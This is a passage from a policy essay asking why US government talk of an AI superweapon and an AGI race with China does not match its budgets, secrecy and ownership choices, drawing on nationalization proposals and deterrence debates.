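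Taking control may also be harder than these writers assume. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how in researchers' heads. Officials can order a company to hand over weights and computers, but they can't easily make its researchers do good work. If that is right, a state that relies on taking over later may gain much less than it expects.

### The real effort may be secret

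The United States kept the atomic bomb secret, and a government that believed in an AI superweapon would presumably want to keep it secret too. The public record would then show only the unimportant part of its AI work. This argument works only if the government could hide such a program, which depends on the program's size.

The US government could have secretly trained a model about as large as the best public one of early 2025. Under the assumptions Berg and Ho used for their national project, roughly 50,000 H100 chips could complete a training run as large as Grok 3's in 100 days. The chips would need about 70 megawatts of power, close to the reported capacity of the NSA's data center in Utah. At $30,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion, which an intelligence budget of more than $100 billion a year could cover.

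A secret program to beat the companies is much less plausible. If their largest runs have grown tenfold since then, the government would need half a million chips and 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The chips alone would cost $15 billion, and a few manufacturers would have to divert them from waiting customers. The program would also have to recruit from a small group of well-known researchers, and it would be a clue if they stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

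Rendall and colleagues don't see the levels of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. Secrecy would also slow the work. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a military program would lose the open research and wide collaboration needed to solve hard technical problems.

The behavior of the intelligence agencies is stronger evidence against a secret government model. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, reportedly to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. That is among the agency's most sensitive work, and it would have little reason to trust a private company with it if it had a better model of its own. Replying that the NSA used Mythos as cover, or that the secret model was good at something else, makes the hypothesis harder to test. A secret plan to take over a company in an emergency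 would be far easier to hide than a laboratory, because it could be written in a classified annex and would need no chips.

### Budgets may lag behind beliefs

In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for experiments with uranium and graphite at Columbia University. By 1946 the government had spent more than $1.8 billion on the bomb. The 1940 budget was a badly misleading guide to American intentions, and it may also be too early to judge them from today's AI budgets.

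The Pentagon's spending plans offer some support for this. According to Transformer, its yearly AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. For 2027 it requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure. Congress had not granted that money by late November 2026, but legislatures often act more slowly than the officials requesting funds.

The history of the bomb supports this explanation less than it first seems to. Officials spent little in 1940 because they doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. They changed their minds in 1941, when British scientists calculated that a bomb would need only a modest amount of uranium, and Roosevelt approved a full effort in January 1942. Spending therefore followed belief fairly quickly. If AI budgets are at the stage the bomb's budget had reached in 1940, the officials behind them are probably unconvinced too,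 and the first explanation would apply.

Roosevelt gave his approval 23 months after the first uranium money, and by December 2026 more time than that had passed since Biden's memorandum. AI need not follow the same schedule, but people who explain the gap between words and conduct as a lag should say how long they expect it to last. The Pentagon committee's report on AGI and the president's budget request for fiscal 2028, both due in early 2027, would make a fair test. If the committee concluded that AGI was near and the request still contained no large increase for it, the gap would look more like a choice than a lag.

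### "The government" is many people

The people who talk about a superweapon may not be the people who control budgets and licenses. If the two groups hold different beliefs, each could be acting consistently with its own, and the gap between words and conduct would appear only when outsiders treat them as a single actor.

There is good evidence that officials disagreed about AGI. Transformer reports that important members of Biden's team grew worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Washington policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. Biden's team concluded that the United States should slow China down by limiting its access to chips. Transformer calls Trump's strategy "far less coherent", with officials divided on whether AGI was near.

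Trump's own party is divided. When he dropped a ban on one of Nvidia's weaker chips in 2025, after personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, officials from his first administration joined security experts in calling the decision "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). In June 2026, with Trump considering federal stakes in AI companies, Sacks warned against nationalization. He called Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public equity a "stupidity tax", according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). Sacks had by then left his White House post, though he still advised the president, and his deputy Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed neither departure to a policy disagreement. Sacks objected to the stakes partly because of his libertarian views and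 partly because he worried about what Democrats might do with them.

The government's approach to who builds AGI barely changed when the administration did, which suggests that differing beliefs don't explain the gap. Biden's team took imminent AGI seriously and Trump's advisers were more skeptical, but both left private companies to build it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who contributed to the same commentary as Nguyen, found more continuity than change between the two presidents' national security memoranda once he looked past the rhetoric. Chip exports are the main exception, since the two administrations treated China very differently, in line with their different beliefs.

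Disagreement between agencies also cannot explain a gap between one person's words and conduct. Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in an order he signed, and Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet he also haggled with Huang over the government's share of chip sales to China. Lawfare described his administration in 2026 as moving toward a policy of "dominating AI by understanding it" but signaling this "inconsistently and ambiguously".

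### The language may serve other ends

Talk of a race can win contracts, exemptions and votes whether or not the speaker believes it. "There's an open secret in DC," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, officials and executives would use this language where it helped them and ignore it when making decisions.

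Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives many examples of AI companies and investors invoking China. In 2017 Sam Altman sought billions in federal money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal.

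*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China in AI, and Sam Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, found that critics say the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests.

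This explains a lot, but having a motive to say something doesn't make a speaker insincere. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates are true believers. Critics and believers can also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for policy institutes that shaped Biden's thinking about AGI.

Warning that China will overtake the United States is useful for a company that wants fewer rules, but describing AI as a weapon is risky for it because governments don't usually leave decisive weapons in private hands. The Cairo Review's essay argues that the more laboratory leaders compare AI to nuclear weapons, the stronger they make the case for state authority over their models. Huang seems to have recognized this risk. He rejects the comparison and says he recommends Nvidia's chips to his family but doesn't advocate "atomic bombs to anybody".

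Self-interest alone would therefore lead companies to drop the weapon comparison once it began to reduce their control. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in June 2026 that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). Executives who keep using nuclear comparisons after such warnings probably believe them, at least in part. Officials have less incentive to drop the comparison, because a president loses nothing by calling AI a weapon and may gain power over the companies.

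### Is there a race to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of an American race with China for world dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one, because China isn't trying to win. He does see a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

His case depends on China. Its AI Plus initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 only proposes to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious national AGI project would need to do. Some Chinese executives want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

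Published plans are imperfect evidence, because a government that had decided to race might hide it. Michael Kuiken, of the U.S.-China commission, told Axios that the United States should assume that how advanced China is could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for spies to report it. That assumption is a sensible precaution, but nothing China did or didn't do could count against it. If it justifies a crash program in AI, it would also justify one in almost any other technology.

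Other writers think a race exists in some form. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees only financial and physical constraints on either. Essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) dispute that the contest is zero-sum at all. Much of this disagreement is about what "race" means. The United States and China both plainly want to lead in AI, but there is little evidence that either government has organized itself to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

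### Should the state take over?

The people who called for public ownership in 2026 were mostly not defense hawks. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) wanted the government to take over the two companies if investors abandoned them, and to align their models with democratic values instead of profit. The journalist Spencer Ackerman came closest to the superweapon reading in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs.

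The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes state control of AI and compares the demand for it to similar demands in earlier technological revolutions. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for accepting federal stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Owning a stake in a company is very different from taking it over, and both sides of this argument sometimes blur the difference.

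Kuiken wanted a national project without nationalization. He told Axios that it would have to use contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also worked through contracts with industry. He left out that the government owned the bomb plants. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which did not address whether anyone could control it.

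Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered a better argument in 2024. He thought a healthy American lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan depends on China not attacking while the United States pulls ahead, and on the American government using its lead for safety. Their second objection looks strong against an administration that has spoken much more about dominance than about control.

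### The risk of provoking a rival

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They argued that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Yet that January, Wang had run a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

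IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank on AI policy, breaks the argument into steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore sabotages the American project, or credibly threatens to.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

The argument concludes that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, but each of its steps can fail. If Chinese leaders see AI as something like electricity, as their planning documents suggest, they don't yet hold the expectation that the argument starts from. They might also not notice a decisive project in time, since progress can come from better algorithms, which satellite photographs don't show. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if companies became very good at resisting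 cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defending deterrence combined with measures to stabilize it. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute with long experience of nuclear strategy, proposed other approaches in 2026. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) agrees that an all-out race would endanger the United States, but favors making the country's AI systems resilient enough that a rival gains little by striking or reaching AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr), from another RAND project, favors mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. A longer RAND paper, which Clark summarizes in *Import AI 473*,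 recommends spending money now to keep many options open, because nobody knows how the technology will develop.

American officials have promised "unquestioned" dominance while spending little public money on it. Fear of provoking China could in principle explain why the United States has no crash program, even if its leaders believe in superintelligence. But a government with that fear would also be careful about what it said, since boasts are easy to avoid and can alarm a rival as much as a budget does. According to the Cairo Review's essay, Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the company's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let private values override national security once AI becomes a core strategic capability.
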